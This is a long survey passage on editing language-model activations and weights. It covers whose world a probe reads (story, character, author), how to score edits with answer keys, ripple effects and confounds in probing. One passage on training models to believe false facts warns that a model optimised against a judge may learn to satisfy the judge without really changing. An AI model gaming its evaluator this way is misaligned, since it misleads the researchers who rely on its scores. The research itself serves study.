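Suppose again that a researcher edits a model's activations until the probe's output for the passport's location changes from "suitcase" to "drawer". The edit might have changed the model's record of the actual world, the world of the story, a character's beliefs or the author's beliefs. Each of these changes would produce a different combination of model outputs.

| What the edit changed | Where the narrator next mentions the passport | Where Tom says it is |
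|---|---|---|
| The actual world | suitcase | suitcase |
| The world of the story | drawer | suitcase |
| Tom's beliefs | suitcase | drawer |
| The author's beliefs | drawer | drawer |

An edit to the actual world doesn't change the continuation. Maria and Tom may not exist, and even if they do, the author has already written that the passport is in the suitcase. The change would only show in other documents, such as a police report on a burglary that evening. If the edit changes the world of the story, the passport is back in the drawer, but Tom remembers packing it and wrongly says it is in the suitcase. If the edit changes Tom's beliefs, he sends Maria to the drawer while the passport is in the suitcase.

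An edit to the author's beliefs works like a lapse in the author's memory. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, put Dr Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in the leg in another. If an author forgets that Tom moved the passport out of the drawer, the characters will all look for it in the drawer, and none of them will wonder how it got back there.

Maria was out when Tom moved the passport, so she probably still believes it is in the drawer. Setting her belief to "drawer" should then change nothing, and a researcher who saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

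The edit therefore has no single correct outcome, and the objection is right about that. The question is still meaningful as long as the researcher specifies which of these worlds the edit is meant to change and checks more than one output. Tom's answer, unlike the narrator's next mention of the passport, can show whether the story has changed or the author has forgotten.

Sometimes the actual world and the world of the text conflict in a model's output. In *Language Models as World Models* (2024), a recorded talk, Andreas describes a student who tried and failed to get a small model to write about a 27-year-old firefighter named Barack Obama. Similarly, given a prompt in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, worked for Apple, the 2021 model GPT-J wrote that he ran Google. The researchers then edited the activation at his name by subtracting a vector for the old fact and adding one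 for the new fact, and the model wrote about Pichai as an Apple executive. The edit changed the world of one text but left the weights the same, so Andreas expects that the model would still name Pichai if asked in a new prompt who runs Google. Larger models can now write the firefighter story without any edit. The next section covers belief revision, the problem of which other facts should change along with Pichai's employer.

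### What a story leaves open

Specifying the world of the story still doesn't settle every fact in it. In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), the philosopher David Lewis gave examples from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, which follows from his address and a map of London, although as far as Lewis knew the stories never state or imply it. But the stories don't settle whether Holmes has an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he first meets Watson, and Lewis thought it absurd to suppose that this question has an answer.

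Lewis considers all the possible worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if some such world where it holds is more similar to the actual world, on balance, than every such world where it doesn't. Worlds where London has its actual layout are closer to ours than worlds where it is rearranged, so in the story Holmes lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo. But the worlds where he has an odd number of hairs are no closer than those where he has an even number, so neither claim is true in the story.

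He also gave a second version, which measures similarity to the world as the author's community believed it to be. The two versions can disagree. In one story, Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper climbed down a bell rope to kill its victim, but real Russell's vipers can't climb ropes. Under the first version, either Holmes got the case wrong or the snake took another route, while under the second he was right if people at the time generally believed that the snake could climb. A model might fill gaps in a story either way, so anyone writing an answer key has to specify which version it uses.

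In the passport story, the suitcase's colour is like the number of hairs, since a world with a black suitcase is no closer to ours than one with a blue suitcase. The passport's location that evening is less clear. Readers assume that Tom didn't take it out again, and a world where he left it alone is arguably more ordinary. Lewis's account explains why readers agree on an answer, but nobody has a way to calculate similarity "on balance", so the account doesn't provide a program that could score one.

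An *information state* is easier to work with. It records what the text has established so far and leaves everything else undetermined. The idea comes from dynamic semantics, on which the beaker study based its labels. In the talk, Andreas illustrates it with a story that begins with Janet and Penny going to a shop to buy presents for Jack. After that opening sentence, the information state contains the people, the shop and the purpose of the trip. It leaves open whether the shop has a purple toy top and whether Jack is there. Later sentences update the state. If Janet buys the top and gives it to Jack, Jack has it and Janet no longer does, although the text describes only the giving.

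An information state is the set of situations that the text still allows, and a sentence that reports an event changes every situation in the set. After the third sentence of the passport story, the passport is in the suitcase in every one, but the suitcase is black in some and blue in others. If the researcher allows for events that the text doesn't mention, by the evening the set also includes situations where somebody has put the passport back in the drawer. An edit to "drawer" would then only narrow the set to those situations, without contradicting the story.

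This also determines how strict the scoring can be. A continuation counts as an error only if no situation in the edited set allows it, so mentioning a blue suitcase would never be an error. Some evidence suggests that models track what is undetermined. Andreas notes that in the beaker study's text adventures, probes could distinguish facts the game had not yet revealed from facts known to be false. This evidence is limited because the labels for unknown facts came partly from another language model.

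### Whose truth a probe reads

Experiments on these distinctions mostly concern the truth of whole statements rather than the location of objects. Burns and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to find what a model knows without any labels. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a probe p on the activations for the two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, to minimise

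[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The idea was that knowledge has this kind of consistency and few other features do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can also satisfy the consistency test. Suppose h is 1 if somebody called Alice would answer yes and 0 if she would answer no. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. So consistency alone can't identify a model's own beliefs, because the opinions of any consistent character pass the same test.

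They then showed that this happens in practice with Chinchilla-70B, a 2022 model. To each film review they added a sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice answering questions about the topic of a text. She was right except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The probes then classified a new text on which Alice had not given an opinion. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method followed her pattern of wrong answers about companies, and these differed from the other half only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

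Farquhar and colleagues only read activations in this study. They acknowledge that the probes in the film review experiment might have tracked whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, rather than Alice's opinion. Probes trained on correct labels did well, so the correct answer was still present in the activations. The experiments therefore show that a probe can easily find someone else's view, but they don't show that the model lacks a view of its own.

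Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied how the surrounding text affects such probes, and also ran interventions. In one example, the prompt affirms premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then answers a school science question about whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. They trained a probe on Llama2-7b, a 2023 model, using answers without premises. The probe's output for such answers averaged 0.50. When premises came before the answer, the average rose to 0.78 if they supported the answer and fell to 0.24 if they contradicted it.

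So the probe's output depended on the text, as it should if the direction represents truth in the situation described. But irrelevant premises moved the output about 90% as far as relevant ones, and strings of random characters moved it slightly further than relevant ones. For a probe trained on answers with premises, irrelevant premises moved the output 58% as far as relevant ones, and random characters 52%. Much of the change that appears to track truth is therefore a response to the presence of any text.

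Schouten and colleagues also tested prompts that call a premise incorrect. A model that relies on the text should treat the premise as false, while a model that relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true should ignore the label. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the version with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) relied on the text more than the version without it. This complicates the reply by Hofweber and colleagues. Instruction tuning isn't the same as training for truthfulness, but here it apparently made the model more likely to accept whatever the prompt asserted.

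The intervention on Llama2-13b moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The probe's probability for answers that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its probability for contradicted answers rose. This is evidence that the direction plays a role in inference, but the measurement used the same direction as the edit, so it doesn't show that the model's output changed.

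### A character who missed something

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, measured how their edits affected answers. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model, to read whether a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" was true in the story and whether Noor believed it. The probes could read the facts of the story from many heads, but Noor's beliefs from only a small group in the middle layers, where their accuracy was over 80%.

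They then added vectors to the outputs of the best heads while the model answered questions about what characters believe. The table gives the model's accuracy when the character saw the change, its accuracy when the character missed it, and the share of stories where it got both versions right.

| Model and edit | Saw the change | Missed the change | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no edit | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
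| Random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "true in the story" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Towards "believed but not true" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no edit | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Towards "believed but not true" | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

In Mistral, the last edit nearly doubled the share of stories that the model got completely right, so it did more than replace one kind of error with another. In DeepSeek, the edit improved answers about characters who missed the change but worsened answers about those who saw it, and the share of stories with both right hardly changed. The edit may just have made DeepSeek more likely to answer against the facts. The direction for the character's belief alone had no useful effect in Mistral, although probes could read that belief.

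Zhu and colleagues use "self" in their title for the view of an all-knowing spectator of the story, which they treat as the model's own belief. But a model can represent that the pitcher contains almond milk in the story without believing anything about a real pitcher. The experiment separates a character's beliefs from the world of the story, but it can't separate either from the actual world or from the author's beliefs. The lookback study by Prakash and colleagues, described with the templated prompts, traces in more detail how a model arrives at an answer about a character's belief.

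### Fictional and invented statements

More recent work compares the actual world with fiction directly. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on real facts, fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They asked each model whether a real fact was true, false or neither, then asked again after a list of 100 fictional or invented statements. They counted how many facts the model had first called true but no longer did. The table gives the median across models.

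| Statements before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of the real-world statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of the fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in the fiction | 17% | 29% |

A list of cities from cartoons and novels changed where models place Surat, though less than a list of invented cities did. It shouldn't have had any effect if models kept the actual world strictly apart from other worlds. One explanation for the smaller effect is that a model recognises Bikini Bottom as part of a particular fiction and can keep it separate, but can't assign Norminsk to any fiction. However, some of the facts that models stopped treating as true may have been classed as "neither true nor false", an understandable answer after 100 lines of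 nonsense.

Dies and colleagues also retrained probes with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. Of the real facts that the original probes had accepted, the new probes rejected less than 2% for cities and less than 8% for word definitions. But relabelling changed only the probe, and the study edited no activations, so these low figures show only that a linear boundary can fit either set of labels.

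Nobody can be sure that an invented name is absent from a model's training data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks invented cities and countries against a database of place names and with web searches, but still treats the resulting statements only as unfamiliar. Maria's passport is more like Norminsk than Bikini Bottom, because the model has not learned about it from a well-known work of fiction. If familiarity keeps fiction separate from fact in the model, an edit to the passport's location may be harder to confine to the story than an edit to a famous character's address.

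## What a model should say after its world state is edited

Even when a researcher has decided whose world to edit and changes the passport's location in the world of the story, the right output may be undefined, because one new fact rarely determines what else has changed. This difficulty also arises in *model editing*, which usually means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems with the practice, several of which come from belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should take in new information.

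### Why one new fact is not enough

Someone who learned from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from some third country. If a researcher inserts this fact into a model, it is therefore unclear how probable "American" should be after "Obama's nationality is". Edits that only deny something often have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other places the prime minister might live.

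The right response also depends on background beliefs, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence for it. If the apple was the last unseen object, it settles whether all ravens are black, but if billions of objects remain unseen, it is almost no evidence. Two rational agents who disagree about how many objects remain should therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple. Likewise, a surprising output after an edit may come from a faulty edit or from an unusual background belief. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that accounted for a model's background beliefs.

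Edits also lack context. A typical request pairs the prompt "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London", but gives no source, evidence or earlier conversation. A person told this would ask whether someone had moved the tower, built a copy or made a mistake, and their conclusions about Seattle would depend on the answer. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found a related effect in models trained on synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true. The resulting belief was deeper when the documents agreed more closely with a full description of the imagined world, while how realistic they were mattered much less.

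Even with full context, many facts only make others more or less likely. If biologists report that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about the new value. Averaging their answers doesn't always help. If half of them say 10% and the other half say 70%, the average is 40%, which none of them believes.

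The most demanding edits are the hardest to score. Hase and colleagues ask what would follow if the moon were made of cheese. One consequence might be that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock, but nobody can list the consequences for the history of the solar system.

### The nearest possible world

Philosophers have studied this problem by asking what makes a *counterfactual* true. A counterfactual is a sentence of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a simplified form of David Lewis's answer, in which the sentence is true if C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. Lewis also adapted his answer to truth in fiction.

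Lewis first took "closest" to mean most similar overall. Kit Fine objected with the example of a button that would let President Nixon launch nuclear missiles. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, so the account makes the sentence false. In 1979 Lewis replied with a ranking of what matters for closeness:

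1. avoid large, widespread violations of natural law;
2. keep history exactly the same over as large a region of space and time as possible;
3. avoid even small, local violations of law.

Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. The world with the short circuit needs an extra small violation and afterwards matches the actual world only approximately, so the world with the war is now closer.

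The highest-ranked worlds match the story for as long as possible, so Tom still moves the passport to the suitcase and somebody puts it back shortly before the taxi comes. But the ranking doesn't determine whether Tom, Maria or a visitor puts it back.

Lewis accepted that worlds can tie in this way. His example, borrowed from the philosopher W. V. Quine, supposes that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, were compatriots. Lewis held that Bizet might then be Italian and Verdi might be French, but that neither "Bizet would be Italian" nor "Verdi would be French" is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, Robert Stalnaker replied that similarity is vague, and that each way of making it precise makes one of the two sentences true. To score a language model, a researcher needs to know how it should divide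 its probability between "Italian" and "French", and neither view specifies this.

Closeness also depends on what the speaker has in mind. A speaker discussing Caesar's brutality can say that he would have used the atom bomb if he had been in charge during the Korean War, while one discussing his choice of weapons can say that he would have used catapults. Some judgments also don't fit the 1979 ranking. If someone declines to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, most people agree that this person would have won by betting. That judgment assumes the coin would still have landed heads, but the ranking gives little or no weight to keeping that result the same. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases.

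In model editing, *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls the old facts that an edit leaves in place the edit's *deduction anchor*. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. If the anchor contains only "Tokyo is in Japan", the tower is now in Japan. If it contains only "the Eiffel Tower is in France", Tokyo is now in France. With neither fact, nothing follows about the country, and with both, the model's knowledge contradicts itself. The paper proves that when an edit inserts a false fact with wider consequences, the result is inconsistent whether the anchor is empty or contains every old fact that the edit doesn't directly contradict.

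They also found that models became less sure which country a city was in when the prompt began with a false statement that the city was near one in a different country. The drop in certainty seemed larger in models that reasoned better. Describing an event that would bring about the new fact, rather than just stating it, made Llama 2 more certain of its answers to related questions. For the passport, this suggests specifying the edit as "Tom changed his mind and put it back" rather than "the passport is in the drawer".

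### Four answer keys for the same edit

Experimenters need to decide what follows from an edit, even if philosophers can't supply a general rule. They have four main options, which can give different answers to a simple question. Suppose the edit puts the passport back in the drawer, and Maria asks Tom where it is. Tom will name the last place he put it, and he is three times as likely as everyone else combined to have put it back. What should he say?

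| Answer key | What the researcher has to assume | Tom's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Set of permitted continuations | which situations remain possible and what can happen in them | drawer or suitcase |
| Hand-written causal model | all the relevant variables and which ones determine which | suitcase |
| Bayesian posterior | probabilities before the edit and the strength of the new evidence | drawer with 75% probability, suitcase with 25% |
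| Same model's output on rewritten text | a rewrite that changes only the intended fact and a model that reads it correctly | whatever the model predicts after the rewrite |

A set of permitted continuations is the least demanding standard. It was enough for the beaker edit, where the rules exclude draining an empty beaker. In the passport story, the set includes both of Tom's answers, which avoids marking a reasonable continuation wrong. But many failed edits also pass, including those that make a possible answer far too likely.

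In a causal model, an edit sets one variable and cuts its links to whatever normally determines it. The researcher then updates only the variables that depend on that variable. Tom's memory depends on his having moved the passport, not on where it is now, so he still says "suitcase". This method gives a definite answer only if the edit is specific enough. Lassiter points out in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* that the "if" part of a counterfactual often gives too little information for it. For example, "not in the suitcase" doesn't give the new location.

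The Bayesian posterior treats the edit as something learned, so it also revises beliefs about the past. If the passport is in the drawer, somebody put it there, probably Tom, and he would remember doing so. The posterior differs from a causal model in the way that two sentences about President Kennedy differ. Since Kennedy was killed, it is true that if Oswald didn't kill him, someone else did. But assuming Oswald acted alone, it is false that someone else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't. A researcher has to decide which kind of "if" the edit represents before choosing between a posterior and a causal model.

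The rewritten text works as it did for the restaurant reviews and needs no theory of what follows. If x is the original story and x′ the rewrite, the researcher measures the distance

D( P(y | x, edit), P(y | x′) ),

where y is a continuation and D is some measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A small distance doesn't mean that the output is correct, only that editing and reading had the same effect. If a model ignores the passport's location altogether, its predictions may be nearly identical in both cases and the edit will look perfect. Comparing x with x′ before any edit can reveal this failure, because a model that uses the location should predict different things after the two texts.

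A model can also misread the rewritten text. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion after a minimal change to the premises. On 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B answered 66.7% correctly before the change but only 46.7% after it. The model was always right when the change added support for the conclusion, but always wrong when the change removed support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. If an edit to the model's activations produced the right conclusion in one of the cases it got wrong, the rewritten-text key would count the edit as a failure.

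Models also don't always treat a statement they read as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with one, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. They also translated its middle-layer activations into vocabulary, and words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more often than with no fact in the prompt. An edit that made the model treat the claim as ordinary knowledge would therefore have a different effect from putting the claim in the prompt. This is probably less of a problem for Maria's passport, since the model has no prior knowledge of where she keeps it.

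### A corpus with calculable consequences

Hase and colleagues built an experiment in which the correct answers could be calculated with Bayesian inference. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated short sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". The sentences used ten relations, which the team arranged in five pairs so that a fact about one relation changed the probability of facts about the other. For example, a person's school affected their likely occupation, and their place of birth affected their likely citizenship.

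For each of 100,000 facts, the corpus contained ten sentences, at least six of which gave the true answer, while the rest could give other answers. It also contained sentences that called a statement true or false or combined statements with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus had 204 million tokens in 1.26 million documents. The team trained a transformer with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus for about five passes, and the model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

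The answer key came from a Bayesian model that mostly counted sentences. It is a Dirichlet model, a standard tool for learning the probabilities of a list of options, and it starts as if it had already seen every option once. If N(o) is the number of times that answer o has appeared for a subject s and relation r, then

p(o | s, r) = (1 + N(o)) / Σ (1 + N(o′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers o′. Suppose there are only three schools, and the sentences about one person name them seven, three and zero times. Their probabilities are 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13.

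An edit counts as extra observations. The reported results use the smallest number that raises the new answer's probability to at least 95%. In the example, moving the person to the third school takes 227 extra observations, since 228/240 = 0.95. The effect on the person's occupation follows from

p(job | person) = Σ p(job | school) · p(school | person).

If 60% of people from the third school are politicians, compared with 10% of those from the other two, the probability that this person is a politician rises from about 14% to 57.5%. The answer key therefore covers consequences that are likely but not certain, the kind that human labellers find hard to score.

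The team then edited the language model. For each of 5,000 test cases, they trained a small change to its MLP weights for 40 steps to make the new answer more likely after the edited prompt. This method resembles ROME, a widely used technique for editing single facts. The table shows how often the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's.

| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Edits that change a downstream answer: before | Edits that change a downstream answer: after |
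|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Same subject, different relation | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Different subject, same relation | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Different subject, different relation | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

The 1% covers cases in which the edit should have changed another answer about the same subject. In one of them, the team gave Grace Stone Coates a new university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but didn't make this inference. Across such cases, the average gap between the model's probabilities for the related answers and the Bayesian ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

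The model was poor at basic logic even before the edits. It should give a statement the same probability that it gives to "true" after that statement, but the two probabilities differed by 0.40 on average before the edits and 0.52 after. Hase and colleagues note that their model was small and that a larger one might do better.

The Bayesian model behind the answer key also makes a strong assumption, because it predicts a person's occupation only from where they studied. It uses sentences that state Coates's occupation only to estimate the statistics for everyone from the same school. But the language model was trained on these sentences and could have memorised them. A different Bayesian model might reasonably give more weight to direct statements about Coates and leave her occupation unchanged. The 1% shows that the edits failed by the chosen standard, but not that every rational agent would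 have changed its answer.

These edits all changed weights, so the 1% doesn't estimate how often activation edits fail. Training strengthened the link between one prompt and one answer. When a later prompt asks for Coates's occupation, the model may retrieve a memorised answer without computing where Coates studied, in which case the edit doesn't change the answer. An activation edit changes a variable during a single run, so later layers can use the new value, as they did in Othello. The model also has no memorised answer to retrieve in the passport story, which may help the edit work. But an activation edit can fail in a similar way if the model computed a consequence at an earlier layer or token and stored it separately.

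The experiment shows that an edit can succeed completely on the question it targets and still fail almost completely on questions about the consequences. A researcher who edits the passport's location and tests only "The passport is in the" would miss such a failure. The uncertainty about which consequences should follow is the same whether the edit changes weights or activations.

### Ripple effects

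Databases of real facts allow a larger but less exact test of consequences. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls the further changes that an edit implies its *ripple effects*. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on facts about popular subjects. The team wrote rules by hand for 54 relations to determine what else should change after an edit. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

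| Criterion | Expected result after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is also Carminowe's sibling |
| Compositionality I | the profession of Prince's sibling is now Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | the new sibling also appears under Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
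| Relation specificity | Prince's mother stays the same |

The last row shows how hard such rules are to write. Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother. If Carminowe becomes Prince's sibling, then Prince has Carminowe's mother, Carminowe has Prince's mother, or they are half-brothers. The edit doesn't determine which, just as the Obama edit doesn't determine his nationality.

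The team tested three methods of editing weights on four models released between 2019 and 2023. They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. They got better results by leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This beat ROME, one of the three editing methods, by 29 percentage points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The result gives some support to using rewritten text as an answer key, since these models derived more of the expected consequences from reading a fact than from having it written into their weights.

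Some of the answers that the benchmark counts as errors may have been reasonable, since "unknown" may be the best answer to a question that the edit leaves open. In a sample of 200 failures by LLaMA after a ROME edit, the model kept its old answer in 20.5%, gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%, and declined to answer in the remaining 45%, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery". With the "Imagine that" prompt, it declined in 71% of failures.

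Later methods have not solved the problem. *ChainEdit* (2025) used logical rules to spread edits to related facts, and called logical generalization the hardest category. *SUIT* (2025) compared three methods on 100 edits to popular subjects. They scored between 19% and 26% on logical generalization, and all three scored zero when the test identified the edited person through a relation to someone or something else, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". But two of them scored 100% on subject aliasing, so they had changed the fact under the subject's different names without connecting it to other knowledge.

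*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measured both kinds of error on RippleEdits. Typical methods correctly updated about 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, and disturbed about 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that edits can also spread to seemingly unrelated facts because the model represents them in similar ways, and that checks on related entities often miss these changes. RippleEdits can't detect them either, because it tests only facts within two steps of the edited one.

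The same criteria can apply to edits that don't change the weights. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) used them to evaluate factual edits made by steering activations. The criteria still require a database and a list of relations, which a story about a passport doesn't have.

### Language models as judges

Free text is hard to check against a list of answers, so researchers increasingly use another language model to score it. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each fact placed before its document, and then put new false facts in the model's prompt. A judge model read each response, including the reasoning before the answer, and decided whether it acted on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses did so, compared with 86% of the trained model's. A list of correct strings could not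 have scored the harder tasks, such as debugging code whose correct fix depends on the false fact.

The team then trained the model further, using a judge's verdicts as the reward, and the score rose again on some tests. They warn that this makes the score harder to trust, because the model may have learned to satisfy the judge without believing the fact more deeply. The same concern applies when a researcher tries many activation edits and keeps the one a judge rates highest.

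A judge could help with the passport story by recognising that Tom patting the suitcase implies a location. But someone still has to decide what the edit implies. Liu and colleagues gave this task to GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote an event for each edit and then five questions with answers. The event had to leave one question open, with "I don't know" as the correct answer, so their benchmark can reward a model for declining to guess. But the answers all come from one model, and if the edited model makes the same mistakes, they will be scored as correct. And if the judge isn't told whether Tom put the passport back, it will have to assume one or the other, and its assumption may change from one continuation to the next.

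## Whether a probe reads the world or the words

Even with a perfect answer key, an edit can only change what the researcher has found in the activations. Most edits start from a probe, which supplies either the reading to aim for or the vector to add. In text, a probe can answer questions about the world correctly by relying on some feature of the wording that varies with the answer. Such a feature is a confound, and an edit built from the probe may then change the model's record of the wording and leave its record of the world alone. (A probe can also mix up two facts about the world that go together, which the next section covers.)

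Some confounds come from names. Language models learn many facts before they read a particular text. For example, Kim and Schuster point out in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023) that eggs often end up in a bowl. If a recipe puts the eggs in a bowl and a probe answers "bowl", the probe may have picked up where eggs usually go rather than where this recipe put them.

A word in the text can also reveal the answer. In the beaker texts, an instruction to drain the fourth beaker leaves it empty, whatever it held before. A probe that detects "drain" gets this beaker right without using any of the earlier steps.

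Phrasing and position can also vary with the state. If every story in a dataset says where an object is and then moves it once, the object always ends up in the last place named, so a probe that only reports that place will always be right. It would fail on the passport story if somebody mentioned a cupboard before the taxi came.

### What the standard checks rule out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how to tell whether a probe has found something in the activations or has just learned the task itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random label that it kept in all sentences. If "walk" drew the label for adjectives, it counted as an adjective everywhere. Random labels follow no rule of grammar,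 so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Their measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe could memorise almost any list of labelled words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

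A control task for the passport example could assign each object a fixed random place, so that passports are always labelled "cupboard" and keys "bag", regardless of where they are in the story. A probe that learns these labels easily has enough capacity to memorise a place for each name. Its accuracy on the real locations would then mean little if objects in the dataset are usually in the same places.

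Another check runs the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Such a network still preserves which word is at each position, which can be enough for a probe to score well. Hewitt and Liang put random layers on top of ELMo's own word vectors, and a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Training barely improved accuracy, but selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe depended less on word identity with the trained layer.

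Control tasks are still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but they have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected to this kind, because fixed random labels may make a rather trivial task that doesn't look like language. The best a probe can do on it is memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for any new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the premise that only the probe can learn the random labels, after finding that selectivity ranked one method as the worst while its other tests indicated the opposite.

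Researchers can also train a probe on some names and phrasings and test it on others. A memorised list won't help the probe with names that aren't on it. This is probably the most demanding of the usual checks, although how demanding it is depends on how different the new names and phrasings are.

| Check | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | the probe is flexible enough to memorise a label for each word | the model's vectors carry typical facts about each name |
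| Network with random weights | word identity and position alone give the same accuracy | training taught the model which words go together, but nothing about this situation |
| Held-out names | the probe learned answers for particular names | the new names have the same associations as the old ones, or a cue word gives the answer |
| Held-out phrasings | the probe learned particular cue words | the order of events gives the answer in every phrasing |

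### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster examined the beaker study in this way. Most beakers had not changed since the opening description, and another 24.9% had started with some liquid and ended up empty. In the remaining 12.4% of cases, a reader has to combine the opening description with the instructions. The probe was right in 3.1% of these cases and 86.8% of the rest. Two thirds of the changed beakers had ended up empty, which probably explains how a probe on the same data could get more than half of the changed beakers right.

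They then built a dataset to block such shortcuts. Each text describes seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three objects, and then lists up to twelve operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains" and gets credit only if it names every object in that box and no others.

| Shortcut | How the dataset blocks it |
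|---|---|
| Usual places of things | random contents, drawn from 100 nouns for things that fit in a box |
| A word that gives away the final state | no operation that simply empties a box |
| Repeating the opening description | separate scores for boxes whose contents have changed |
| Familiar wording | a version in which the test and the worked examples share only the words "the" and "into" |
| Filling slots in a remembered text | no opening that matches a training example except for the object names |

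A harder version adds an instruction to move "the contents" of one box to another without naming them, so the model has to work out what the first box held.

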